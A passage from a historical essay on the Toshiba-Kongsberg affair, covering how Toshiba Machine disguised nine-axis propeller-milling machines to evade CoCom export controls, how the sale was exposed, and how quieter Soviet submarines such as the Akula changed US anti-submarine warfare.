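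Cutting such blades by machine takes several movements at once. In numerical control, a computer steers the machine tool, and the number of axes is the number of movements it coordinates at the same time. With two axes, a tool can move in and out and up and down against a turning workpiece, which is enough for round parts such as a propeller's hub. With three, it can reach any point in space but always points the same way. With five, it can also tilt to approach any point from any angle. A skewed blade twists along its length and may partly overlap its neighbour, so a cutter that can't tilt will not reach all of it.

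Tilting also makes the surface smoother. A rounded cutter leaves a ridge between one pass and the next, with a height of about

s² / 8R

where s is the distance between passes and R is the radius of the curve along which the cutter meets the metal. A ball-shaped cutter with a radius of 25 mm, making passes 10 mm apart, leaves ridges 0.5 mm high. A five-axis machine can use a flat-ended cutter instead and tilt it slightly, so that it meets the surface along a much flatter curve. For a cutter of the same radius tilted by 5 degrees, R in the formula rises to about 290 mm, and on a nearly flat surface the ridges shrink to 0.04 mm. To match that, the ball-shaped cutter would have to make its passes 3 mm apart and would take more than three times as long.

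Workers can also grind the ridges off by hand, and a skilled worker can make a blade very smooth. But making seven large blades the same shape to within a fraction of a millimetre is much harder by hand, because each stroke of the grinder removes an unmeasured amount of metal, and the worker has to keep stopping to check the blade against a gauge.

The Soviets wanted Toshiba Machine's MBP-110, which had nine axes. The Tokyo District Court, in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), described it as a pair of five-axis machines that shared one axis (5 + 5 − 1 = 9). The shared axis was presumably the propeller's rotation, since both cutters would have to follow it. With two cutters working at the same time, the machine could cut a blade from both sides, which saved turning over a casting that weighed many tonnes and lining it up again. Each cutter still had only five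 axes, so the machine couldn't produce any shape that a five-axis machine couldn't. The big gain in quality comes from going from two or three axes to five.

The MBP-110 was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. Wicken's Norwegian study of the affair, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), gives its weight as 100 to 120 tonnes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives more than 220,000 kg, probably a mistake for pounds, since 220,000 pounds is about 100 tonnes. A machine like this can help reduce cavitation and the propeller's tonals, but not the noise of the pumps, gears and generators inside the hull.

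### What CoCom prohibited

CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had 16 members by 1987, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987). The committee kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods that might have military uses. All members had to agree on what to restrict. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item generally had to ask for an exception, which also required every member's consent.

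CoCom had no treaty. A Japanese commentary on the court case, *The export and provision of machine parts and technology*, gives two reasons. In France and Italy the left was so strong after the war that a public treaty might have failed or caused a political crisis. Publishing the lists would also have shown the Communist countries which goods and technologies the West was trying to keep from them. Without a treaty, CoCom's decisions were not binding in international law. Each government applied them through its own laws, customs officers and police, and CoCom could not punish a member that failed to do so.

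It also had very few staff. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who wanted stricter controls, described a secretariat of about a dozen people with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Until 1976, he wrote, it had no computer system, no intelligence capability and no military advisers.

Japan's legal basis for enforcing CoCom's restrictions was weak. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the foreign exchange law allowed the government to restrict exports only for economic reasons, which seemed to rule out CoCom's restrictions. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which issued export licences, kept applying them under the same law. Parliament did not add security clauses until 1980, by which time Toshiba Machine had already heard from its Soviet customers.

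Wicken writes that in 1982 and 1983 a company could sell the Soviet bloc a numerical controller for machine tools only if the controller coordinated no more than two axes at once and was not a programmable computer. The rule therefore allowed the sale of two-axis machines for turning round parts but not machines that could cut a twisted blade.

Exporters doubted that everyone obeyed the rules. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because a French supplier could provide similar presses, and took the request to CoCom. The French had already exported theirs without asking the committee, but CoCom still rejected the American request because France had never admitted to the sales. In Norway, according to Wicken, many businessmen saw the rules as an American trade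 weapon, and a technical magazine complained that American computers went to the Soviet Union almost freely while Norwegian ones had to be slowed down first.

### The deal

Toshiba Machine was one of Japan's leading makers of machine tools, with about 3,700 employees. The electronics group Toshiba owned just over half of it. Toshiba Machine had begun selling to Communist countries in 1975, after the oil crisis reduced demand for its products, and called the effort the SR Project, after the Soviet Union and Romania. According to the Tokyo District Court, these customers were attractive because their planned economies provided steady orders, their governments paid reliably, and they asked for little service after the sale.

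In the autumn of 1979 Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. (Wrubel dates the request to early 1980, but Wicken and the Japanese commentary agree on 1979.) Hitori Kumagai represented Wako Koeki at its Moscow office. The company found Toshiba Machine, which sent a salesman, Ryozo Hayashi, to Moscow. *Betrayal*, a 1987 American magazine article in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Trade* file, reports that Tekmashimport's representative at the talks, Anatoly Troitsky, was also a KGB officer, and that the Soviets chose the MBP-110 from Toshiba Machine's catalogue.

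Both sides knew that the sale was illegal. Under the plan, Toshiba Machine would build the nine-axis machines but export them as two-axis boring and turning mills, and technicians would restore the other seven axes after they arrived. The disguise was plausible because a turning mill for very large parts is also a huge machine with a rotating table, so an official looking at the size, the price or the crates would have found little to question. The Tokyo court accepted that Soviet officials had proposed this way around the rules and counted that in the company's favour.

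The Soviets insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, although Toshiba Machine normally fitted its own. Wicken found no explanation, but notes that Kongsberg had recently had its breakthrough in the Soviet market with a large order for the town of Volgodonsk, which it began delivering in 1978. *Betrayal* suggests another reason. Kongsberg's NC 2000 controller often ran simple two-axis machines and was legal to export in that form, but a technician could convert it to nine axes with a few changes to the wiring and circuits that were almost impossible to detect. If so, the Norwegian controller made the disguise work, because it could be exported legally and converted to the illegal form a few months later.

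Bernard John Green, a British sales manager, negotiated for Kongsberg. The company nominally agreed to supply a two-axis NC 2000 made for trade with Eastern Europe, but the version could actually coordinate all nine axes. Kongsberg also sold the Soviets programming units and, according to King's College London, software for designing and producing propellers.

Wako Koeki then stepped back because it traded with Vietnam, among others, and export officials were watching it. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, became the seller on paper. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it had used C. Itoh to avoid making the licensing officials suspicious. It is less clear whether C. Itoh knew what it was selling. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, Toshiba concluded from its own inquiry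 that Wako Koeki had known everything and C. Itoh had apparently known nothing. C. Itoh did deal with Kongsberg over the controllers, but the papers would have shown only a two-axis model.

In 1981 the companies split the deal into five contracts. C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines of unspecified type, with five years of service and spare parts. Kongsberg's trading company sold Tekmashimport the NC 2000 controllers and a separate service agreement. In another contract, it agreed to deliver the controllers to Toshiba Machine, which would fit them before shipment. In the other two contracts, Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine each agreed to pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

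On 24 April 1981 the parties met at C. Itoh's office in Moscow and initialled all 120 pages of the machine contract, which described ordinary two-axis tools. According to *Betrayal*, Toshiba Machine and the Soviets had already signed a secret protocol that provided for the upgrade. Kongsberg signed its contract the same day, for about $2 million. The four machines cost about $17 million. The Tokyo court put their value at 4,125 million yen, nearly the same amount at the 1983 exchange rate.

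### Licences and crates

On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to MITI for permission to export a two-axis machine called the TDP 70/110, which did not appear in the company's sales brochures. The stated customer was an electric power utility in Leningrad. MITI certified that the machine was not on the restricted list.

The ministry received about 200,000 applications a year, according to *Betrayal*. Even the 34 inspectors for CoCom rules that it had in 1987 would each have had to handle more than 20 every working day. The Tokyo court found that officials trusted large trading companies and assumed an application was true unless something about the case was unusual. In May 1987 the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri* reported that a MITI official had written the company a memo on ways to avoid the rules. But the company lied in its application, which suggests that it still had to deceive somebody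 at the ministry.

Norway's controls were no stronger, and only six officials were in charge of export licences in 1987. Kongsberg told the trade ministry that its controller was for less sophisticated machinery, and labelled the equipment "spare parts". Wicken points out that customs services in Norway, Japan and the United States lacked the capacity to inspect exported goods. They checked the paperwork and otherwise relied on companies to police themselves.

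Toshiba Machine needed almost two years to build and test the machines and fit them with the controllers. It shipped them between December 1982 and June 1983. Kumagai watched from a pier in Yokohama as dockers loaded one, packed in several dozen wooden crates, onto a Soviet freighter. Customs had approved the shipment without opening any of the crates.

US officials believed that all four machines had reached the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad by August 1983. According to King's College London, two were installed by that December and the others later. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six visits to the Soviet Union to set the machines up, and Kongsberg's staff trained the operators. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines they had ordered. Dozens of people in three countries must have seen at least part of what was going on, but for more than two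 years none of them told the authorities.

The machines did not satisfy the customer at first. After an inspection in Leningrad, Tekmashimport made a claim against Toshiba Machine, which agreed to send twelve new cutter heads and modified software free of charge. The cutter heads, which had cost about 23 million yen to make, left Yokohama on 20 June 1984 for a Soviet port on the Black Sea. An employee of another trading company, Mitsui, carried the software and manuals to Moscow in hand luggage without knowing what they were. In early July, someone from Toshiba Machine's side gave them to an employee of the Baltic yard. The later criminal case against Toshiba Machine concerned only this repair job.

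### Four machines or eight

Early reports of the affair mention four machines, and later ones mention eight because they include a second order. In April 1983, before it had shipped the last of the nine-axis machines, Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four five-axis milling machines of its MF series for $10.7 million. It told MITI that they were drilling machines, and MITI again raised no objection. The machines went to Leningrad in 1984, and all were running by the end of that year.

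The second sale became public in June 1987, several weeks after the first. In September, Toshiba published a 45-page report that it had commissioned from law firms in New York and Tokyo. The lawyers counted eight machines, four of each kind. *Betrayal* lists five of the smaller machines, for a total of nine, but the lawyers had access to Toshiba Machine's staff and surviving records, and the US embassy in Tokyo also counted four of those.

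| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 4 MBP-110 | 4 MF series |
| Axes | 9 | 5 |
| Declared as | Two-axis boring and turning mills (TDP 70/110) | Drilling machines |
| Contract | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Shipped | December 1982 to June 1983 | 1984 |
| Price | About $17 million | $10.7 million |
| Controller | Kongsberg NC 2000 | Not from Kongsberg, according to Toshiba's inquiry |

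The smaller, five-axis machines may have mattered more to the Soviet Navy. An 11-metre propeller is far too big for a submarine. American officials first assumed that the nine-axis machines were for submarines, but came to believe that the yard used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. The geometry allows this, because a five-axis machine can cut any blade that a nine-axis one can if it is large enough to hold the propeller. *Betrayal* estimates that each nine-axis machine could produce 12 to 17 propellers a year, so four could have made about 50 to 70. The submarine fleet needed far fewer, so the machines were probably used for other work too, even if they did cut some submarine propellers. The Tokyo court found no proof that the exports had harmed international security, and whether they made Soviet submarines quieter is still disputed.

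### Earlier sales

Another Western company had equipped the Baltic yard before Toshiba Machine did. Some Toshiba Machine employees who were in Leningrad in 1983 told Toshiba's inquiry that they had seen a "very twisted propeller" on a milling machine made by Forest Line, a French company. They also offered the excuse that they had believed other countries were breaking the rules with such sales too.

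Toshiba had an obvious interest in this story, because the US Congress was considering a ban on its products, but nobody firmly contradicted the story. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* said that "the French equipment was already there" and argued only that Soviet submarines had not become silent until the Japanese machines arrived. The managing director of Forest Line's parent company said he knew of no such sale, and that any irregularity by one of the firms that later formed the group could only have involved equipment ordered and delivered in the 1970s.

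The Norwegian police reached a similar conclusion when they investigated Kongsberg. After seven months, they reported in 1987 that a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied the Soviet Union with 140 computerised control systems between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most had gone first to manufacturers in other European countries, who attached them to their own milling machines and exported the machines. Two had ended up in China. The police also found signs that American companies might have broken the rules, and passed these on to Washington.

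The newspaper is wrong to say that all 140 systems helped to make silent submarine propellers, because Kongsberg's large 1978 order went to Volgodonsk, an inland town whose main factory made equipment for nuclear power stations. The police report still supports what the Toshiba employees said, because it named Forest Line among several European firms that had diverted restricted technology since the 1970s. Norway had its own motive for publishing the report, since Congress was also threatening Kongsberg, but the report was unflattering to the state-owned company.

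Forest Line apparently went on selling heavy milling machines to the Soviets until at least 1986, according to American sources cited in 1988 in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*. The sources said that these machines were for making aircraft fuselages and turbine blades, and that the company had used false licence applications much like Toshiba Machine's. The French authorities had arrested four people by 1988.

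Because of these sales, the Baltic yard was already cutting complicated propellers under computer control when the Japanese technicians arrived, and the Toshiba deal added to the equipment it had. The yard's managers also had years of practice in buying restricted tools, which may explain why the Soviet side came to the talks with a method of evading export controls ready.

### Kumagai's letter

Hitori Kumagai left Wako Koeki in 1985 after a dispute with the company. In December he wrote to CoCom's chairman in Paris, Ranieri Tallarigo, and described the sale in detail.

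Accounts of Kumagai's motives differ. Japanese officials said that he had first threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and Wicken repeats this as an allegation. Kumagai said that he felt remorse over the deal. The officials had reason to discredit him, because he had exposed their failure, but a grievance against his old employer plainly played some part. His account of the sale was nonetheless correct.

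Some Pentagon officials maintained that they had uncovered the sale themselves from a series of clues, including reports of quieter Soviet submarines. The dates suggest that Kumagai's letter came first, because *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA analyst in the agency's journal, dates the first American intelligence that the Soviets had acquired a large number of important machine tools to early or mid-1986. The two versions are also compatible. According to *Betrayal*, investigators at the Pentagon's office for technology security had been collecting hints of a Soviet search for submarine technology, and Kumagai's letter showed them how some of these hints were connected.

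Tallarigo had no investigators, so he showed the letter privately to Japan's delegate, who passed the matter to MITI. When MITI asked Toshiba Machine, the company denied everything. The Tokyo court later found that its executives and the others involved had agreed to destroy documents about the sale and give the ministry a false report. The files still held the contracts and technical papers for two-axis machines, which were consistent with one another because they had been prepared to deceive the same ministry in 1981. In March 1986 the Japanese delegate assured Tallarigo that the accusations were unfounded.

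MITI could not inspect the machines, which were in a Soviet shipyard, but it could have compared the application with Toshiba Machine's catalogue, questioned the engineers who had travelled to Leningrad, or asked Norway about the controllers. It seems to have done little more than ask the company and believe its answer. Like the American agencies that failed to suspect their own ciphers during the Walker years, the ministry was investigating its own mistake. It had approved the export, and it was the only part of the Japanese government responsible for licences.

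The Americans had no more success at first. They raised the matter with Tokyo in 1986, and that December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defence, went there with fuller evidence. The Japanese government rejected it, using information from Toshiba. Some people in Washington didn't want to believe the story either. The CIA analyst recalls that a senior Pentagon official insisted he knew Kongsberg and the company was clean, until he saw the evidence.

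In January 1987 the United States presented its case at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation, while Japan denied the charges again in March. After the story reached the American press, MITI opened another inquiry, and Toshiba Machine sent it more false statements, stamped with the company president's seal. The denials ended on 30 April, when the Tokyo police seized the company's files and its employees' diaries. They questioned one employee for 22 days, and the staff began to confess.

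The failure of the first inquiry limited the charges that prosecutors could later bring. Japanese law gave them three years from an illegal export to bring charges. When Kumagai wrote his letter, that period was just running out for the first machine but had up to six months left for the other three. It had expired for all four by the time the police arrived, and for the five-axis machines by the time of the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could therefore charge the company only over the replacement cutter heads and the software.

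## 1978 to today: the Soviet fleet becomes quiet, and what followed

The Victor III, an attack submarine, was the first Soviet submarine to surprise the US Navy with its quietness. It first deployed in 1978, four years before the first Japanese milling machine left for Leningrad. Two years before that deployment, the Navy's specialists had lost credibility by predicting that a Delta submarine would be quiet, but it turned out to be loud. According to Cote, the Navy did not fully understand the Victor III's significance until 1981.

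### Victor III

Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, told a Senate committee in March 1984 that the Navy had "misjudged the absolute sound and pressure levels" of the Victor III. The submarine was quieter than estimated and very hard to find, and American forces had done worse against it than the Navy had predicted. Planners who overestimate a submarine's noise by 10 dB will expect to hear it at three to ten times the true detection range and will space their aircraft and buoys too far apart.

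Watkins also said that towed arrays covering the low frequencies had been effective every time. The Navy was putting extra money into low-frequency detection "so that we can go after the propeller blade rates". Cote infers from this that the higher tonals, such as those from the generators, had become faint, and that Soviet designers had probably begun rafting their machinery. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on what the Americans were listening for and doesn't show how good the rafts were.

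The Soviet Union built 26 Victor IIIs. In November 1983, one became tangled in the towed array of the frigate USS McCloy, 475 miles off South Carolina, and had to surface. The accident shows how close such a boat could get to an American warship, though not whether McCloy's crew had heard it coming. *The War Beneath the Seas* describes an exercise in the Pacific in early 1985 in which an American attack submarine imitated a Victor III's noise and tactics. The American submarine was the only vessel to get past the ships and aircraft protecting a carrier, which it then "destroyed".

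### Sierra and Akula

Two more classes of attack submarine followed in the early 1980s. The Sierra had a titanium hull, and the Soviet Union and Russia built only four. The Akula had a steel hull and almost the same power plant. Shipyards at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, and Komsomolsk, in the Far East, built 16 Akulas between 1984 and 1996, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Akula Class Russian Nuclear Attack Submarines*.

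That article also lists what the designers did to make the Akula quiet. They put nearly all the machinery on rafts and isolated it twice. Rubber mounts separated the machines from the raft, and pneumatic shock absorbers separated the raft from the hull and bulkheads. Vibration therefore had to pass through two sets of springs, one after the other. In the simplest model, at frequencies well above those at which the machine and the raft would bounce, the share of a vibrating force that gets through both sets is about

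(f₁ / f)² × (f₂ / f)²

where f is the frequency of the vibration, f₁ is the bounce frequency of the machine on its mounts and f₂ is that of the raft on its shock absorbers. If both are 5 Hz and a pump vibrates at 50 Hz, one set of springs gives a reduction of about 40 dB and two sets give about 80 dB. As with a single raft, a real submarine gets much less.

The outer hull had a coating 64 mm thick to weaken the echoes of active sonar, and the pressure hull inside it had a thinner coating to reduce noise. The single seven-bladed propeller was 6 metres across and turned at no more than 200 revolutions a minute. Cote attributes the propeller to the Toshiba machines, a claim that is part of the dispute over how much the leaks mattered.

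The Akula displaced 12,770 tonnes submerged, about three times as much as Thresher, partly because of its double hull and big ballast tanks. It could still reach 33 knots, and it cost 300 million roubles in 1984. According to the Naval Submarine League, it could detect targets at more than three times the range of the previous generation of Soviet submarines, because it made less noise and there was less interference with its sonar. Assuming spherical spreading, that is a gain of about 10 dB.

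Cote cites Vice Admiral Lee Baggett's February 1985 testimony to the Senate committee for the view that the Akula was close to parity with every American submarine except the improved Los Angeles class. The Los Angeles class had entered service in 1976, after the Sturgeons, but the first improved boats were still under construction when Baggett testified. The Akula was also very new, so he was probably relying on few recordings, and perhaps partly on a forecast.

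Later statements supported Baggett. The U.S. Naval Institute (1989) reported that, according to the Navy, the Akula reached its noise levels ten years earlier than the Navy had expected. The Naval Submarine League's article rates the Soviet boats even higher, with the Akula and Sierra roughly equal to the improved Los Angeles boats and the Victor III equal to the first Los Angeles boats. But Baggett is the better guide to noise alone, because the article compares the submarines as a whole, including their weapons. It also rates seven Victor IIs as equal to the first Los Angeles boats, even though SOSUS could detect Victor IIs well.

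### Published noise figures

The fullest set of published figures comes from Miasnikov, who estimated the strongest tonal between 5 and 200 Hz for each class of Soviet missile submarine and added the Akula for comparison. The last column of the table applies his figures to a hypothetical passive sonar with an array gain of 20 dB and a detection threshold of 5 dB, in 75 dB of sea noise. The calculation assumes that sound loses 60 dB over the first kilometre and another 10 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, and it uses the midpoint where Miasnikov gives a range of values.

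| Class | Strongest tonal (dB) | Speed (knots) | Detection range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 140–145 | 4 | 180 km |
| Yankee | 135–140 | 4 | 56 km |
| Delta I and II | 130–135 | 4 | 18 km |
| Delta III | 125–130 | 4 | 6 km |
| Typhoon | 125 | 4–8 | 3 km |
| Delta IV | 120 | 4–8 | 1 km |
| Akula | 110 | 4–8 | 300 m |

A better array or a quieter sea would lengthen the distances, but the classes would stay in the same order. A listener who could hear a Yankee from across a strait would have to be very close to an Akula to hear it.

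These figures are uncertain. Miasnikov generally assumed that each new class of missile submarine was 5 dB quieter than the one before, so the steady fall in the table partly reflects that assumption. His figure for the Akula comes from specialists he does not name, and he gives no figure for the Victor III or the Sierra. He also reports that wear makes a submarine about 5 dB louder over its life.

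Russian testimony supports Watkins's statement that American crews were listening for Soviet submarines at low frequencies. According to a Russian specialist whom Miasnikov cites, submarines built at the end of the 1980s had no tonals above 100 Hz, at least below 8 knots, though Miasnikov elsewhere puts the limit at 200 Hz. The first nuclear boats had produced a series of tonals at multiples of 50 Hz. If the tonals at higher frequencies were gone, American crews would have had to listen at lower ones.

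### What parity meant at sea

According to Cote, the Akula could elude SOSUS, which had relied on narrowband processing since the early 1950s. This method divides sound into narrow frequency bands to pick out tonals, the steady tones that a submarine's machinery makes. At long range, the Akula's low-frequency tonals were fainter than its own broadband noise, so they no longer stood out. Using narrower bands did not make the broadband noise easier to detect, because each band then contained less of the submarine's noise as well as less of the sea's.

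The blade rate was still present but very hard to exploit. If the Akula's speed is roughly proportional to its propeller's turning speed, the propeller makes about 48 turns a minute at 8 knots. With seven blades, that gives a blade rate of nearly 6 Hz and a wavelength of more than 250 metres. A SOSUS array 1,000 feet long is only slightly longer than that, so at this frequency it can barely separate sounds by direction and shuts out little of the sea's noise.

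In 1989 a panel of experts reported to the House Armed Services Committee on what quieter Soviet submarines meant for the U.S. Navy. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the panel's finding that the loss of effectiveness in narrowband passive sonar would affect "virtually every phase" of American anti-submarine warfare. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying*, the panel expected that even improved passive sonars would not detect the newest Soviet submarines at adequate ranges.

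In early 1984 the Soviet Union began sending Delta ballistic-missile submarines and older cruise-missile submarines towards the United States, as what it called an "analogous response" to the new American missiles in Western Europe. American officials were unimpressed because the Deltas were easier to find in the Atlantic than in Soviet home waters. Navy Secretary John Lehman said he would invite the Soviets to send them all.

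The Akulas that followed could carry the SS-N-21, a nuclear cruise missile with a range of up to 3,000 km. American early-warning systems could not reliably detect the missile, so an undetected Akula might have destroyed a command centre or a bomber base without warning. American forces struggled to find and track these submarines. Captain Thomas Maloney, who took part, told Cote that in several incidents "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find a single one and stay in contact with it. He was surely exaggerating, but the task had become harder. A decade earlier, a submarine like Batfish had been able to trail a Yankee for weeks with some help from SOSUS and a patrol aircraft.

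### Searching together

The US Navy had let its skill at hunting quiet submarines decline. While Soviet nuclear submarines were loud, the navy had little need for many kinds of vessel to search together, and it had left much of that work to its allies. In the mid-1980s, Destroyer Squadron 31 in San Diego began to relearn the skill by practising on the Akulas that patrolled in the Pacific.

Before an operation, intelligence staff ashore gave the squadron's crews a much fuller account of the target, including its earlier patrols and where it would probably go. During the operation, ships and aircraft sent their findings back to the SOSUS stations, which could then listen in a particular place. This would have been difficult in the 1970s, when the people who guarded the network were reluctant to share its data. It became possible because the operating forces gained more control over it.

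With few steady tonals to follow, the searchers had to rely on transients, brief sounds that a submarine makes from time to time. A transient showed only where the Akula had been a moment earlier, and only aircraft were fast enough to reach the spot before the submarine moved away. They dropped buoys close enough to pick up its broadband noise, and could also quickly rule out false contacts. Destroyers and frigates began to carry two helicopters instead of one so that they could sustain these searches.

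The searchers also learned from hearing nothing. Suppose a submarine is equally likely to be in any of four areas, and a search of the first area, which would find it 80 per cent of the time if it were there, finds nothing. The chance that it is in the first area falls from 25 to about 6 per cent, and the chance for each of the others rises to about 31 per cent. The Navy repeated this calculation for each sensor to map where the submarine was most likely to be, and sent its short-range sensors there.

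Such operations could succeed, but they used a great many ships, aircraft and crews for each submarine. Several Akulas approaching at once would have occupied much of the fleet. The Soviet Union also had more submarines, and a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1987) warned that American submarines could lose a war of attrition if they fought the Soviet submarine force alone. The writer argued for combining them with ships and aircraft.

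### New ears

The Navy also tried to repair its surveillance network. One of the new systems, SURTASS, was in effect a mobile SOSUS array. A ship with a civilian crew towed a long line of hydrophones and sent the data by satellite to computers ashore, which could do far more processing than any aboard. SURTASS could go where the fixed arrays worked poorly, but it was still passive, so a quieter target would shorten its range too.

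Another approach was to detect submarines at short range instead of relying on sound that had travelled a long way. The Fixed Distributed System (FDS) was to use many simple, upward-facing sensors on the sea floor. Each would cover only a small cone of water, but sound would reach it by a short, direct path. Fibre-optic cable could carry the data from all of them ashore. The drawback was that a barrier once covered by a few long-range arrays would need a great many of these sensors.

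Low-frequency active sonar, or LFA, revived the idea behind Project Artemis, the Navy's attempt in the 1960s to search whole oceans with a giant transmitter. The strength of an echo does not depend on how quiet the target's machinery is, so rafting gives no protection against LFA. The Akula's coating probably gave little protection either, because a 300 Hz sound wave in water is 5 metres long, and a layer 64 mm thick hardly affects it. But the transmitter still reveals the searcher's position, and echoes from the sea floor can hide the submarine's echo, as they had in the Artemis trials.

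### Seawolf

The most expensive response was a new attack submarine, the Seawolf. The Navy wanted a boat designed around the last possible improvements in passive sonar. Cote names two key characteristics, a much higher tactical speed than the Los Angeles class and a much larger load of weapons. Tactical speed is the fastest speed at which a submarine can still detect an opponent before the opponent detects it. A submarine that can listen at 20 knots searches twice as much water in a day as one that has to slow to 10. The Seawolf had eight torpedo tubes, against four in the Los Angeles class, and carried more weapons because its designers expected it to find many targets near Soviet bases, far from resupply.

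A bigger hull also left more space for quiet mountings. The Navy said the new boat would be three times as effective in combat as a Los Angeles-class submarine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear U-Boat*. Critics in Congress doubted this and pointed out that the Akula could dive deeper and go faster.

The Navy planned to build about 30 Seawolfs, three a year, at more than $1 billion each. It budgeted over $820 million for research on them from 1988 to 1991. Critics asked whether an improved Los Angeles, or a cheaper boat the size of a Sturgeon, would do instead. In 1991, when Congress was reconsidering the Seawolf, the Naval Submarine League noted that the Los Angeles class cost less than half as much.

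Congress also funded research outside the Navy. It gave DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, $112.8 million in 1988 and $95 million in 1989 to explore new submarine technology. The House panel had found that the Navy's laboratories and shipyards were too busy maintaining the existing fleet to do enough research on the next one, and that powerful interests inside the Navy hindered innovation. The Navy had kept its world lead in quieting for more than 20 years through constant small improvements, but the panel thought these were no longer enough.

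### Going forward

While the U.S. Navy still had an advantage over most Soviet submarines, it planned to use that advantage close to their bases. In a war, American attack submarines would enter the bastions and hunt the missile submarines there. The Soviet Navy would then have to keep its best attack submarines at home to guard them, and these could not threaten ships crossing the Atlantic. Admiral Kinnard McKee, the director of naval nuclear propulsion, defended this plan to Congress in 1986. In the same hearing, he predicted that the two sides' submarines would eventually become equally good and that "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything".

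The plan did not require the Americans to be quieter than an Akula. Most of their targets would be Deltas and Typhoons, and even the quietest of these was 10 dB louder than an Akula by Miasnikov's figures. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the roughly 65 Soviet missile submarines were in port at any time, so in peacetime the Americans had only about 7 to 13 to follow. The Barents Sea is too shallow for convergence zones, but its smooth bottom reflects sound well, and people who had operated there often described the sonar conditions as excellent.

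Most outside analysts were sceptical. Once a war started, dozens of missile submarines could leave port and scatter across the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk and the waters under the Arctic ice. The forces hunting them would then have to search a huge area for targets that were getting quieter and could be detected only at short range. The Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986) asked whether the strategy was a clever feint or a foolhardy manoeuvre, since it meant attacking part of the Soviet nuclear force early in a conventional war.

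The outcome would have depended largely on whether American submarines reached the Soviet ports before the missile boats left. If they had, they could have attacked the boats as they came out, limited mainly by how many torpedoes they had. At least three times in the 1980s, the Navy sent its whole attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to show Moscow that its submarines might get there in time.

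The Soviet Navy behaved as though it took the threat seriously. Its worldwide exercises of 1975 had practised attacks on distant shipping lanes, but by the mid-1980s its exercises concentrated on protecting its own missile submarines. In 1987 the US Navy Secretary said it was positioning and training its forces to counter the American strategy. This is good evidence that the strategy tied down Soviet forces, but not that the hunt for those submarines would have succeeded. A shortage of money would also have kept the Soviet Navy closer to home, and the Naval Submarine League judged the explanations for the change inconclusive.

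### Since 1991

The Soviet fleet as a whole never became as quiet as the American fleet, even after its best submarines matched their American counterparts. In 1989 only about a third of Soviet nuclear attack submarines were the quieter Victor IIIs, Sierras or Akulas, according to the Naval Submarine League, and the Soviet Navy had at least 50 old nuclear boats to scrap. But the share of quiet submarines was rising, and Soviet yards launched nine submarines of all types that year. Cote thinks that no American response came close to restoring the old advantage, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 saved the US Navy from a contest it was beginning to lose.

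Both countries then built far fewer submarines. The United States completed only three Seawolfs, at more than $3 billion each by the figures in *Seawolf Class*. The price was so high partly because the design cost was spread over three submarines instead of about 30. Russia kept finishing Akulas after the Soviet collapse, and they remained a worry. In the mid-1990s Miasnikov wrote that people in the West believed the Akula to be much quieter than modern American attack submarines. This is a stronger claim than any Baggett made, and it is hard to reconcile with his exception for the improved Los Angeles, although later Akulas may have been quieter than the first.

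By 2000 Cote was more concerned about small non-nuclear submarines. German and Swedish builders had developed engines that need no outside air, so a boat could stay submerged much longer without using its snorkel. Iran and China had bought Kilos, Russian diesel-electric submarines. Miasnikov puts the Kilo 8 to 13 dB below the Typhoon and Delta IV, which would make it about as quiet as an Akula. Such boats lack the speed and endurance of a nuclear submarine, but a country defending only its own coast doesn't need much of either. Meanwhile, the US Navy was giving more of its ships, aircraft and training time to attacking targets on land.

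The Severodvinsk yard began the first boat of the Yasen class, Russia's successor to the Akula, in 1993, but it entered service only in 2014. That year Rear Admiral Dave Johnson, who was in charge of the US Navy's submarine construction, named it as an example of the tough opponents that American submarines would face.

China started much further behind. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence published a chart that ranked China's newest nuclear attack submarine, the Type 093, as louder than the Victor III, a design by then more than 30 years old. The office expected the next Chinese class, the Type 095, to be louder than the first Akulas. China has built newer boats since then. In November 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of American forces in the Pacific, said he expected Russia to provide China with submarine technology that could narrow the American lead. Drawings and advice could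 save Chinese designers years of trial and error, but Chinese yards would still have to cut the gears, balance the pumps and check every mounting themselves.

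## 1985 to today: exposure, punishment and the reform of controls

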